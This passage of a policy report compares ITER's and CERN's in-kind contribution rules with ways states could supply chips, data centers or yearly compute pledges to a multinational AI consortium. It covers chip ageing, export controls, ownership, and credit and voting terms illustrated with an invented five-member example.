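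Fermilab admitted the error promptly. Its engineers worked with CERN on reinforcements that crews could fit to the other magnets without removing them from the tunnel, and the repaired design passed its test in July. CERN canceled a short low-energy run planned for late 2007, blaming several small delays as well as the failed magnet.

The mistake could have happened in any design office. In-kind delivery mattered because the people who designed the supports worked in a different laboratory from those who tested the complete assembly. The repair went fairly quickly because both sides had experienced accelerator engineers and wanted the same machine to run. ITER's assembly crews had a much larger job, with two separate defects and far heavier components.

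CERN's own equipment later caused a longer delay. In September 2008 a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed, damaging a long section of the collider and stopping it for more than a year. CERN was responsible for that connection. The collider had also started three years later than an early target of 2005, although CERN had bought most of it centrally. A cash-funded machine thus had a worse accident in a part its builder controlled, which weakens the case for blaming ITER's defects on in-kind delivery.

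### The case for ITER's approach

ITER's magnets are the best evidence that its members can build a complicated machine through in-kind contributions. In June 2025 ITER announced that the United States had completed the sixth module of the central solenoid, so the members had finished all the machine's major magnets. Japan and Europe made the 18 toroidal-field coils from conductor supplied by six members, an arrangement that seemed likely to produce mismatched parts.

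The magnets were also late, and they have yet to work together at full power. But the members made them to a common standard in many factories, and the magnets did not need a recovery program as large as the one for the vessel and shields. Evidently, splitting a component among several countries does not necessarily lead to serious defects. Conductor may be easier to split than a vessel, because each length can be tested before it is wound into a coil, while the edges of a vessel sector matter most when they meet those of another sector.

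The second achievement is that no member has left since the treaty entered into force. The project has lasted through American threats to withdraw, steep increases in Europe's costs, a pandemic and a war involving one of its members. The treaty made withdrawal expensive, and finished hardware gave each government something to lose. It is hard to know whether members contributing only cash would have been as patient. Workers and companies halfway through an order argue against withdrawal, whereas the pressure over a cash payment comes mostly from a finance ministry that would rather leave.

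Members that find it hard to leave may also find it hard to insist on reform. The 2013 assessment came seven years after the members signed the treaty, and the people who had to approve its recommendations represented the same governments whose interests the recommendations were meant to realign.

### How much of the delay comes from the method

In-kind delivery caused or worsened at least two problems: costs rose while the ITER Organization could still change designs at the agencies' expense, and the international schedule became unreliable. Auditors and officials who examined the project closely provided the evidence for both, and the members changed their rules in response.

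How far in-kind delivery caused the defects is much less certain. If a single central buyer had prevented both the bad bevels and the cracked pipes, which is a generous assumption, installation would have avoided a 31-month stop. That is a large part of the four-year delay to full operation but only about a quarter of the ten-year delay to the end of assembly. The stop also would not explain most of the delay before 2022, since the 2016 plan had already put first plasma nine years after the original date for completing the machine.

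A firmer estimate would require a comparable machine that one organization bought with cash, and none exists. The Large Hadron Collider used an existing tunnel and a type of accelerator CERN already understood. The European Spallation Source is smaller and doesn't have to hold a burning plasma. ITER combined an unusually high in-kind share with unusually difficult engineering from the beginning, so nobody can tell from its final date how much delay each caused.

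## How chips and data centers differ from scientific equipment

ITER's late components were still useful when they arrived. The first European vacuum vessel sector was about as useful to the machine in 2024 as it would have been ten years earlier, because no better version had come out in the meantime. AI chips delivered years late would be outclassed by newer ones, because Nvidia, the American company that sells most AI chips, releases a better one roughly every year.

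### Ageing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, though the data also fit doubling times from 1.4 to 2.3 years.

Suppose it doubles every two years. A state promises $100 million worth of a particular chip and delivers it 18 months late. By then the same money would buy 2^(18/24), or 1.68, times as much performance. The calculation for the late chips is

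1 ÷ 1.68 = 0.59

so they provide about 59 percent of what the money would then buy. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured, the figure is 55 percent.

The rate of improvement varies widely around these averages. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then by about 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At the first rate, chips delivered 18 months late would provide 92 percent of the performance that the same money could buy by then. At the second rate, they would provide 35 percent. Any fixed yearly discount would therefore be wrong most of the time, although members might still prefer it to arguing about every delivery.

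Fixed credits like ITER's could reward states for delivering computing power late. If a state earned a set credit for a set amount of computing power, it could wait 18 months, buy that power for 59 percent of the original price and still collect the full credit. ITER's members also keep any savings, but they rarely save by waiting, because steel prices and wages tend to rise. A consortium also could not keep one price list for decades, as ITER has. Nvidia's GB300, which made up about half of tracked chip spending at the end of 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016.

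For a project that wants to train leading models, a delay does more harm than the hardware's drop in price suggests. The computing power used to train such models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). If that continued, the largest training runs would grow about elevenfold in 18 months, and a cluster designed to match the leaders at the start of that period would arrive with less than a tenth of the computing power it needed.

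Company accounts give a rough idea of how long operators expect to keep their servers. Meta has assumed a useful life of 5.5 years for most of its servers since January 2025. Amazon shortened its figure for some equipment from six years to five at the same time, citing the pace of AI development. These are accounting assumptions, and operators may run a chip longer or replace it sooner. But after five years of 49 percent annual improvement, the same money would buy about seven times as much performance, and the old chips would take up power and floor space that new ones could use.

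A treaty with ITER's initial term of 35 years would outlast six or seven sets of chips. Members would therefore have to contribute repeatedly, and a government that fell behind could not catch up just by sending what it had originally promised.

### Few suppliers

In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips that Epoch AI tracks, about 80 percent of it on Nvidia's. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay. Measured by computing power, Nvidia's share is about 73 percent.

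Google's TPUs are a second large source of AI chips, and supply is growing. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. That was double the previous quarter's total. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, so governments may soon have more choice.

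Still, most states that contributed chips would buy them from one of a few foreign companies. If six governments bought the same Nvidia chip, their domestic companies would learn very little about making chips, and it would be simpler for the joint project to collect the money and order all the chips itself.

Some likely members have chip industries of their own. South Korea makes much of the memory that goes into AI chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei and Cambricon. A state without such an industry might contribute a data center to create work at home, but it would probably spend most of the money on imported equipment.

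Standard products have advantages for a joint project. A consortium could start from recent chip prices, whereas ITER had to commission its own estimates. Epoch AI puts an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. If one member failed to deliver, the others could work out fairly quickly what a replacement would cost, and no member would be the only maker of a particular part, as Russia is at ITER. But the members would all depend on the same suppliers. A shortage or an export ban could make every member late at once, while problems at ITER's factories mostly occur one at a time.

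Chips are also less interchangeable than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI bases its figures on peak theoretical performance, but warns that performance on real tasks depends heavily on software, memory and the connections between chips. Ten thousand Huawei chips and ten thousand Nvidia chips would be hard to combine into one cluster of twenty thousand. Performance per dollar also varies. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American limits on sales to China, provided about a seventh as much peak performance per dollar as the GB300. If credit were based on peak performance, a government that could buy only the H20 would have to spend far more to earn the same credit.

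Hardware that passes a performance test might still be insecure. Before connecting contributed machines to a shared cluster, the other members would want to check where the machines came from, what software was already running on them and who could access them remotely. ITER's acceptance tests show whether a component works, but a compute consortium would also have to decide whether it trusted the hardware. It would probably need its own inspectors, since members might not accept each other's word.

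### Other uses

ITER's magnets and CERN's detector parts are of little use elsewhere. But a government could reassign 10,000 chips overnight from a joint project to its weather service, universities, armed forces or a paying customer by changing who can log in.

This makes compute easier to contribute. A finance ministry that will not commit money to a unique machine for 20 years might lend a cluster for three years, because the cluster would still be useful if the project collapsed. A state with spare capacity could contribute it without building anything new.

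It also makes compute easier to withhold. A chip shortage or security crisis would tempt several governments at once to keep their machines for use at home, and three or four members could do so in the same month.

A member delivers a magnet to ITER once, and after ITER accepts it, the member cannot use it to put pressure on anyone. But a member that keeps its chips at home and shares their use has to keep providing computing time for as long as the agreement lasts. It can withhold a little at a time by giving the project's jobs lower priority or taking longer over repairs. Regular reports like those of CERN's computing grid would reveal large shortfalls, but a member whose center ran 5 percent below what it had promised could plausibly blame ordinary faults.

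The main incentive to stay would be access to the joint model. The strength of that incentive would depend on how the model compared with what a member could buy from a company. If the joint model were a year behind the commercial ones, the threat of losing access would be weak.

### Place

The largest known AI data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI found that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Such a data center needs about eight times as much continuous power as ITER's site. Few places have that much spare electricity and a grid connection to carry it, so a state with a suitable site can offer something harder to replace than chips.

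If the computing power that a given sum buys grows 49 percent a year, chips bought when construction begins will provide well under half of what the same money would buy when the building opens. It therefore makes sense to build first and buy the chips last. But this means the host has to spend its money before the other members have sent anything, and it could be left with an expensive empty building if they change their minds. Once the chips are installed, the other members are the ones at risk, because the host controls the electricity, access to the building, the staff's visas and the permits needed to take the machines out of the country.

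Suppose Canada owned 20,000 chips in a data center in France and the two governments had a dispute. Canada would have a good legal claim to the chips, but France would have physical control of them. If a tribunal took two years to decide in Canada's favor, the returned chips would provide less than half the computing power that their original price would then buy. Ownership would help Canada more against other claimants, such as creditors of the data center's operator, than against the French government.

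Spreading the hardware over several countries reduces this risk, but training across several sites involves slower connections and extra copies of the model.

### Export controls

The country that exports a chip can keep legal control over it long after the sale. ITER's exemption for members' export laws has been a minor issue, but for AI chips such laws could determine which states can join a compute pool.

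#### The American rules

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Its latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip export limits by using the chips remotely in other countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, describes the rule in detail. Exporters now need a license to send covered chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

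"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 30 times as many chips of a similar kind.

Three features of the rule would affect a consortium directly:

- The threshold covers linked data centers together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Members could not stay below it by dividing a cluster among several countries.
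- The rule covers later changes of use, even when whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. A consortium that admitted a Chinese company as a user in its fifth year could need a license for chips it had been running since its first.
- Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not free them from the rule.

It is less clear how the rule would treat an international organization. The test depends on where a company has its headquarters, which makes it hard to apply to a body based in Geneva with China among its members. The members would need an answer from the US government before they ordered anything.

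The destination can also trigger a license requirement. The rule restored license requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might be diverted. For those five, it exempts sales to qualifying buyers or users headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports them. A Brazilian ministry that wanted to host a joint cluster would need a license for its chips, while an American company building one in Brazil might not.

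US export policy on AI chips has changed faster than states can negotiate a treaty like ITER's. The government issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce the system. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January 2026, and the November rule formally removed most of the 2025 system, including its export classification for the weights, or parameters, of AI models. The November rule is itself interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027.

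#### China's draft

China's proposed export controls deal mainly with know-how. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. They cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15.

China's proposed export controls on AI clusters start at 10,000 accelerator cards, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). A Chinese company would need a license to export a complete hardware and software plan for a data center of that size, or to hand over the source code that manages one. It could still sell finished chips abroad, although the draft restricts the technology for designing advanced ones.

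China could therefore contribute chips fairly easily under its own rules, but it would need a license to show the other members how to build and run a large cluster with them. The draft is less strict when a Chinese company stays in charge. The ministry's spokesperson promised near-automatic licenses for computing centers that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad, and for joint research that uses foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025, would get extra help with technology sharing.

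A jointly trained model could also need a license. According to 荣's article, a model counts as one of the most capable if it meets any of three tests: it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best. If members trained such a model in China, the Chinese side would need permission to install it in another member's data center unless the model was already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that letting the other members use it over the internet would not count as an export.

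Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register before they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of its owner. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect and also applies to exports that were under way when the announcement appeared.

| What crosses the border | American rules in force | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
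| Advanced chips | License for many destinations, and for any destination if restricted companies will get significant compute | No license for finished chips |
| Remote access to computing power | License for the chips behind it, if restricted companies get more than the threshold | Using a Chinese model over the internet needs no license |
| Plans and software for a large cluster | License where software or technology tied to the chips would serve a restricted data center | License from 10,000 accelerators |
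| Trained model | The 2025 classification for model weights no longer exists | License to install a restricted model abroad, unless it is public |

Both governments make it easier to put computing power abroad when one of their own companies keeps control of it. Handing equipment over to an international body, as ITER members do, would in some cases require more licensing than a company building its own data center in the same place.

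### Private ownership

Many governments that might join a consortium own very little of the hardware they would be expected to contribute. Companies own most of the computing power used for leading AI models. Epoch AI notes that Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own work and for renting out through their cloud businesses. JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine for AI work, has less than 2 percent of the computing power of the largest known AI data center.

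A government has the clearest right to contribute chips if it buys them. But it then has to compete for supply with companies that order far more, and it bears the cost as the chips age.

Leasing is quicker if a company has spare capacity, but the government would be contributing hardware that the company still owned. The lease might forbid other states from using the machines, let the company move the work to different hardware, or expire before the government's commitment to the consortium did. If an Asian government leased a data center from an American company and the joint project wanted to admit a Chinese user, the project would need the company's consent and might also need a license from the U.S. government.

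Some governments could also requisition computing power in an emergency. They would normally have to compensate the owner and might face a long court dispute over the amount. A company that expected this could put its next data center in another country, so a state that requisitioned capacity to meet one year's promise might have less to offer the year after.

ITER's agencies also depend on private companies, but they order equipment before it is built, and the manufacturer has no better customer for a magnet made to ITER's drawings. The owner of an AI data center can usually find another customer, and may need the machines for its own models. A state that promised this capacity to other members before signing a contract with the owner might not be able to get it.

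## Three ways to contribute compute and the terms each needs

Published plans for a joint AI project are more definite about how much computing power it would need than about who would supply it. They also differ on whether the project would own its machines.

### What the proposals cover

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Member states would support the facility collectively and forbid large training runs elsewhere. The paper suggests Singapore as a possible location but sets no terms for supplying the chips.

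Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, supplied a budget in 2024. They estimated that a European project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The cost over three years came to €31.5 billion:

- chips: €13 billion
- buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure: €6.5 billion
- connections between the chips: €5 billion
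- staff: €4.5 billion
- energy: €1.5 billion
- other operations: €1 billion

They would put the chips on at most five campuses, because spreading them over every participating country would slow training too much. They also advise against renting from foreign cloud companies, because that would leave Europe dependent on those companies.

The International Center for Future Generations' follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes a joint undertaking like Fusion for Energy and EuroHPC, funded by the EU, national governments and companies. Countries that host computing sites might also make an in-kind contribution by financing their own infrastructure, but the funding plan leaves open whether that spending would count toward the host's share.

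*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a US-led partnership that would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers would already have ordered the current one. The clusters would be in the United States. Allies would share the cost and contribute what they have, such as Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, or cheap French and Canadian electricity. French electricity seems of little use to a cluster in the United States, so this part of the plan seems to require some sites abroad.

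The American government would consult its allies but make the decisions. Belfield expects allies to have some influence because they could withdraw. That influence would shrink once they had paid for chips in American data centers, unless the agreement gave a departing member something back.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes starting with security and safety research and pooling computing power for larger models later. In one version, companies would share a site's electricity and guards but keep separate chips. He leaves open whether the joint body would buy chips itself or serve as an umbrella organization for companies and governments that buy them.

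*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed a project of mid-sized economies, without the United States or China. The project would have a few core sites and accept "distributed in-kind contributions". Members could contribute money, computing infrastructure, data or people, and their access would depend on how much they gave.

Using Epoch AI's data on known clusters, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had compute equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, about 7 percent of the American figure. A project like theirs would therefore have to buy most of its hardware new. They project that the cost of a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028. Five states splitting the 2028 cost equally would each owe about $4 billion.

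The proposal closest to a treaty is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress. It is modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Members would contribute money, goods or services, and their votes would be based on their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and host half of the compute. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

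The draft treaty has no rule for converting a contributed data center into equity, and the valuation could decide who controls the project. Suppose the United States contributed its 52 percent entirely in data centers, the other members paid their 48 percent in cash, and auditors then valued the data centers at 20 percent less than agreed. The American contribution would fall from 52 to 41.6 and the total from 100 to 89.6. The United States would then hold about 46 percent and lose its majority.

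Governments have made more progress on shared access than on a joint project. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for seven AI gigafactories, with €10 billion of public money and a target of €20 billion from private investors, according to the nonprofit The Good Lobby. In October, TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reported that Canada is joining EuroHPC's network of supercomputers. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos, one of Abecassis's co-authors, argued that distributed investments like these are not enough without a single research center.

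Some also doubt that such a project could succeed. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says middle powers have not built a framework of their own to complement Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined.

The proposals mostly leave out contract terms, such as how to value chips that arrive late or what a departing member owes. ITER and CERN have rules that negotiators could adapt to three forms of contribution. The periods and percentages in the drafts below are placeholders.

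### Chips shipped to a common site

Under the form closest to ITER's, members send chips to one site and the consortium becomes their owner.

- Value: Members agree on a price per unit of performance, measured on real AI training programs. The price lasts for one four-year round of contributions, whereas ITER's prices last for the whole project.
- Acceptance test: The consortium checks where the machines came from and what software they contain, then runs agreed programs on them for 30 days. As at an ITER hold point, silence does not count as clearance.
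- Credit: The member earns credit when the machines pass. ITER also gives credit for earlier milestones such as an approved design, but a finished commercial chip has none worth rewarding.
- Title: The consortium becomes the owner on acceptance, as the ITER Organization does. It may later sell the chips but must spend the proceeds on compute.
- Upkeep and replacement: The consortium pays for power and repairs from cash dues, and the member hands over the manufacturer's warranty. A new round of contributions starts every four years. ITER's agencies have a limited duty to repair defects but no duty to send newer models.
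- Priority of use: The consortium schedules all the chips as one cluster. Members receive time for their own projects in proportion to their credit, as at EuroHPC, but cannot claim particular machines.
- Late delivery: Credit falls with each month of delay. After six months the consortium may buy substitutes and charge the member, as the ITER Organization may when an agency cannot fulfil a Procurement Arrangement.
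- Exit: A departing member leaves its chips behind and pays what it still owes for the current round. This is milder than ITER's rule, under which the member owes its whole contribution to construction.

The four-year round is based on the average chip life that the International Center for Future Generations assumes. Shorter rounds would keep prices closer to the market but require more negotiation.

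If each member deposited a fifth of its contribution at the start of a round, the consortium could begin buying immediately, whereas ITER must first negotiate a payment from a member that has already failed to deliver. The agreement should also provide that a refused export license excuses a member from shipping chips but not from paying their value. ITER's treaty leaves this point unclear.

The host would still have physical control of every member's chips. Forethought's kill switches would let other members stop the host from using the cluster alone, but not from shutting it down.

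### A national data center dedicated to the consortium

A member could instead build a data center at home, keep title to it and reserve it for the joint project. Institutes at CERN keep title to their detector parts on similar terms, although the parts are in CERN's cavern.

- Value: Members agree on a yearly price for use of the center. As with the "core" value at CERN's experiments, the price covers equipment and outside contracts but not the host's own staff.
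- Acceptance test: The center runs at full load for 30 days before it earns anything, and repeats the test every year. Inspectors can enter without notice, unlike ITER's, because the host could quickly reassign the machines.
- Credit: The host earns credit every quarter for the capacity it has made available.
- Title: The host remains the owner but may not sell, mortgage or reassign the machines before the end of an agreed term. This adapts Article 6.12 of CERN's General Conditions, which keeps an institute's equipment available until the experiment is complete. If a company owns the machines, it has to sign too.
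- Upkeep and replacement: The host repairs the center and replaces enough chips to maintain the agreed performance. CERN's institutes share maintenance, but here only the host has everyday access.
- Priority of use: Joint work has first call on the whole center. In a declared emergency, the host may take back a tenth of the capacity for 30 days and must repay the hours within a year. CERN has no comparable exception, presumably because nobody needs a calorimeter in an emergency.
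- Late delivery: The host earns nothing until the center passes its test. After six months it pays for rented capacity, an adaptation of ITER's rule on substitutes.
- Exit: The host gives two years' notice and keeps the center open while the others move their data, as CERN's grid requires for at least 12 months. Inspectors then check that no copy of the joint model remains.

The yearly price has to take into account that the host keeps the building. On Juijn and colleagues' figures, one of five equal campuses would cost about €4.9 billion to build and equip, of which €3.6 billion is for chips and their connections and €1.3 billion for the building and its machinery. If the hardware lasts four years and the building lasts 20, a year's use is worth

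3.6 ÷ 4 + 1.3 ÷ 20 = 0.965

or about €965 million. Over four years the host would earn €3.86 billion in credit. The missing €1.04 billion is the remaining value of a building it can still use or sell. If the consortium credited the full cost at the start, the other members would be helping to pay for a national asset.

Hosts need protection too, because they spend so much before the other members contribute anything. *French consortium to bid for EU's AI datacentre fund* (Crellin and Marchandon, 2026) reports that the AION consortium, a group of French companies, expects to spend €10 billion on one data center and is seeking EU money for it. A government would be unwise to start a project of this size unless the other members promise to credit the capacity for a full term, whether or not they use it.

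Technical controls might eventually make the host's promise easier to enforce. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. With such chips, a host could not secretly train its own model on the joint cluster, though it could still cut the power. Belfield expects the feature to take time to develop.

### Yearly pledges of capacity

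The third form copies CERN's computing grid. Members promise a set amount of capacity for the coming year, and their computing centers own and run the machines.

- Value: Members state their pledges in a common unit like the grid's HS23, but based on AI programs. Each site must be large enough to do useful work.
- Acceptance test: The consortium sends test jobs at unannounced times. It compares the results with availability targets like the grid's.
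- Credit: Only capacity that the center actually makes available counts, as in the grid's 2004 draft agreement.
- Title, upkeep and replacement: All three remain the center's responsibility, as on the grid. The center can change its machines as long as it still provides the pledged capacity.
- Priority of use: Joint jobs go first during the pledged hours, and the center can use the rest as it likes. The grid relies on a promise of best efforts.
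- Late or missing capacity: The center makes up lost hours in the next quarter or pays the market price of renting them. The grid has no financial remedy.
- Exit: A member may leave at the end of any pledge year but must keep joint data accessible for another 12 months, as on the grid.

A small version of this already exists for finished models. Cloud companies and public computing centers in Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Norway and Australia pooled capacity to answer users' questions with Apertus, an open Swiss language model, according to an October 2025 column in the Dhaka Courier. The work of answering questions can be split into separate jobs, so this is not evidence that the same centers could train a leading model together.

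Yearly pledges are easy to make but also easy to reduce. A member could avoid every penalty by pledging almost nothing the following year, so the agreement might bar members from cutting a pledge by more than a fifth from one year to the next. The charge for undelivered hours also matters, because centers can sell those hours elsewhere. Even xAI, an AI company, now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic, according to Leicht. If the charge were less than a customer would pay for the same hour, a center could make money by breaking its promise.

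### An invented example with five members

The following states and figures are invented. States A, B, C, D and E each agree to contribute the equivalent of 10,000 chips running continuously for four years. The agreement values each contribution at 100 credits. A, B and C deliver on time. D ships its chips to the common site 18 months late. E keeps its chips at home and diverts a fifth of its pledged hours to other users.

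With a fixed price like ITER's, D earns 100 credits when its chips pass their test and E earns 100 for its installed capacity, so all five states have equal shares despite the late delivery and the diversion.

If the consortium credits only delivered hours, E earns 80. D's chips run for 30 of the 48 months, so it earns

100 × 30 ÷ 48 = 62.5

This is still generous to D, because compute gets cheaper and D delivered only the later, cheaper hours. Suppose the price of a given amount of compute halves every two years. An hour delivered *t* months after the start is then worth 2^(−t/24) of an hour on the first day. Adding up the value of D's hours from month 18 to month 48, and dividing by the value of a full four years, gives

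(2^(−18/24) − 2^(−48/24)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−48/24)) = (0.595 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.46

so D earns 46 credits. E still earns 80 if it diverts the same fraction every month.

| | Fixed price | Hours delivered | Hours adjusted for falling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 100 credits, 20% | 100 credits, 22.6% | 100 credits, 23.5% |
| D | 100 credits, 20% | 62.5 credits, 14.1% | 46 credits, 10.8% |
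| E | 100 credits, 20% | 80 credits, 18.1% | 80 credits, 18.8% |
| A, B and C together | 60% | 67.8% | 70.4% |

The price adjustment matters most if D tries to catch up. To supply all its promised hours in the remaining 30 months, D would need 1.6 times as much computing power. But prices have fallen by about 40 percent, so this would cost only 95 percent of the original contribution. If the consortium counted hours alone, D could be 18 months late, earn full credit and save money. With the adjustment, D needs almost 2.2 times the computing power and must spend about 29 percent more than it originally owed. This penalizes the delay but still lets D avoid losing its share.

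#### Votes

Suppose major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. With equal votes, A, B and C have 60 percent and need either D or E to agree. If votes are proportional to delivered hours, the three have 67.8 percent and can decide alone. D and E together can then no longer block a decision, including any about how to measure everyone's contributions.

Keeping votes fixed for each four-year round would be safer, and similar to ITER, where votes follow agreed shares. The consortium could suspend the votes of a member that stayed far behind, a sanction the International Center for Future Generations suggests for misconduct. As another safeguard, Forethought would also require two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, which means four of the five in this example.

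#### Access

Access can follow deliveries more closely because members can correct it every month. Suppose the joint project uses half of the available compute and the members share the rest for their own work. The five states promised 500 credits' worth of hours but delivered 442.5. The table shows how those hours could be divided, without adjusting for prices.

| | Equal shares | Shares by hours delivered | Diverted hours deducted in full |
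|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 44.25 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 44.25 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| E, besides the 20 it diverted | 44.25 | 40 | 30 |
| Joint project | 221.25 | 221.25 | 231.25 |

If the members split the time equally, A, B and C, which delivered punctually, each lose more than a tenth of the time they expected, and D gets as much as they do. If time is instead shared according to the hours each member delivered, A, B and C each get their full 50.

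But it still rewards E, which loses only half an hour of access for every hour it diverts. E ends up with 60, its 40 plus the 20 it diverted. To remove the gain, the consortium has to deduct diverted hours in full, which leaves E with 30 plus 20, or 50, the same as A. Discouraging diversion would take a larger deduction, since an hour used at home during a shortage may be worth more than an hour at another time.

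Even then, the joint project is short of the 250 it expected. Changing the members' shares adds no compute, so the consortium still needs money or spare capacity to fill the gap.

### Cash and central purchasing

CERN pays for its accelerators mainly from members' dues, and an AI consortium could do the same. Each member would pay its share in installments, and the consortium would buy, own and maintain the chips. Members would not have to value anybody's hardware, but they would still need rules on access, missed payments and withdrawal.

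Cash also works better when a member contributes late. If D paid in full after 18 months, the consortium could buy about 1.68 times as much computing power as the same money would have bought at the start. Over the remaining 30 months, those chips would provide slightly more hours than D originally owed. The project would still have lost time, but the consortium rather than D would benefit from the fall in prices.

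A single buyer can order one kind of chip, with matching connections and software, and time its purchases to the opening of the building. It also has more bargaining power, since one order for €13 billion of GB200s would probably get better terms and an earlier delivery date than five orders for €2.6 billion each. Belfield's advance purchase would be difficult to organize without a single buyer. Forethought similarly argues that governments could reduce the uncertainty facing chip manufacturers by promising to buy a very large number at a future date. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* also recommends shared procurement and standards, though for deploying AI systems and not specifically for training them.

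Nor would most members give up much by paying cash, since few of them have a chip industry that would gain from the orders.

The main argument for in-kind contributions is that a project may otherwise get less, or nothing. A central purchasing office cannot spend money that a parliament withholds, as Congress did with US cash for ITER. A government can more easily justify a data center at home than machines in another country.

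In-kind contributions can also include things that money can't buy quickly. A government with spare electricity and a completed grid connection can save a consortium years of waiting. A state with an existing cluster can offer it within a month, before a new central buyer could finish hiring staff. Using several large sites also makes the project less dependent on one host.

The case for contributing in kind is much stronger for sites and existing machines than for new chips. A member that buys standard chips only to ship them to a common site is doing procurement that the consortium could do better. Contributing new chips makes sense mainly if the member manufactures them itself, can get a price the consortium cannot, or has a legislature that will pay for hardware but not for dues.

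### Conditions that favor each form

Central purchasing suits members that can commit money for several years and agree on a host, and that want to train one large model as soon as possible. If their budgets depend on a yearly vote, they should collect a large part of the money for each round in advance.

Shipping chips to a common site also requires trust in the host. A dedicated national center is more attractive when the members cannot agree on one location and at least some of them can build a site large enough to train a complete model. The country that owns the center has to accept intrusive inspections, and the other members have to accept that ownership lets it decide the outcome of a serious dispute. If it will not admit foreign inspectors, the members should not use its center for their most important training runs.

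Pledges are best for work that divides into separate jobs, such as testing models or answering users' questions. They also suit states that want to try cooperating before committing billions, and small members whose computing centers could not train a leading model. A consortium would take a considerable risk by depending on pledges for a single large training run.

Members can contribute in different forms. If five states split Juijn and colleagues' €31.5 billion budget equally, each would owe €6.3 billion. The buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure cost €6.5 billion, so a state that hosted all the campuses could cover its share by providing this infrastructure. The other four could pay cash for the chips, staff and running costs. The host would be credited with slightly more than its share if the members counted the full construction cost, and considerably less if they counted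 only the years of use.
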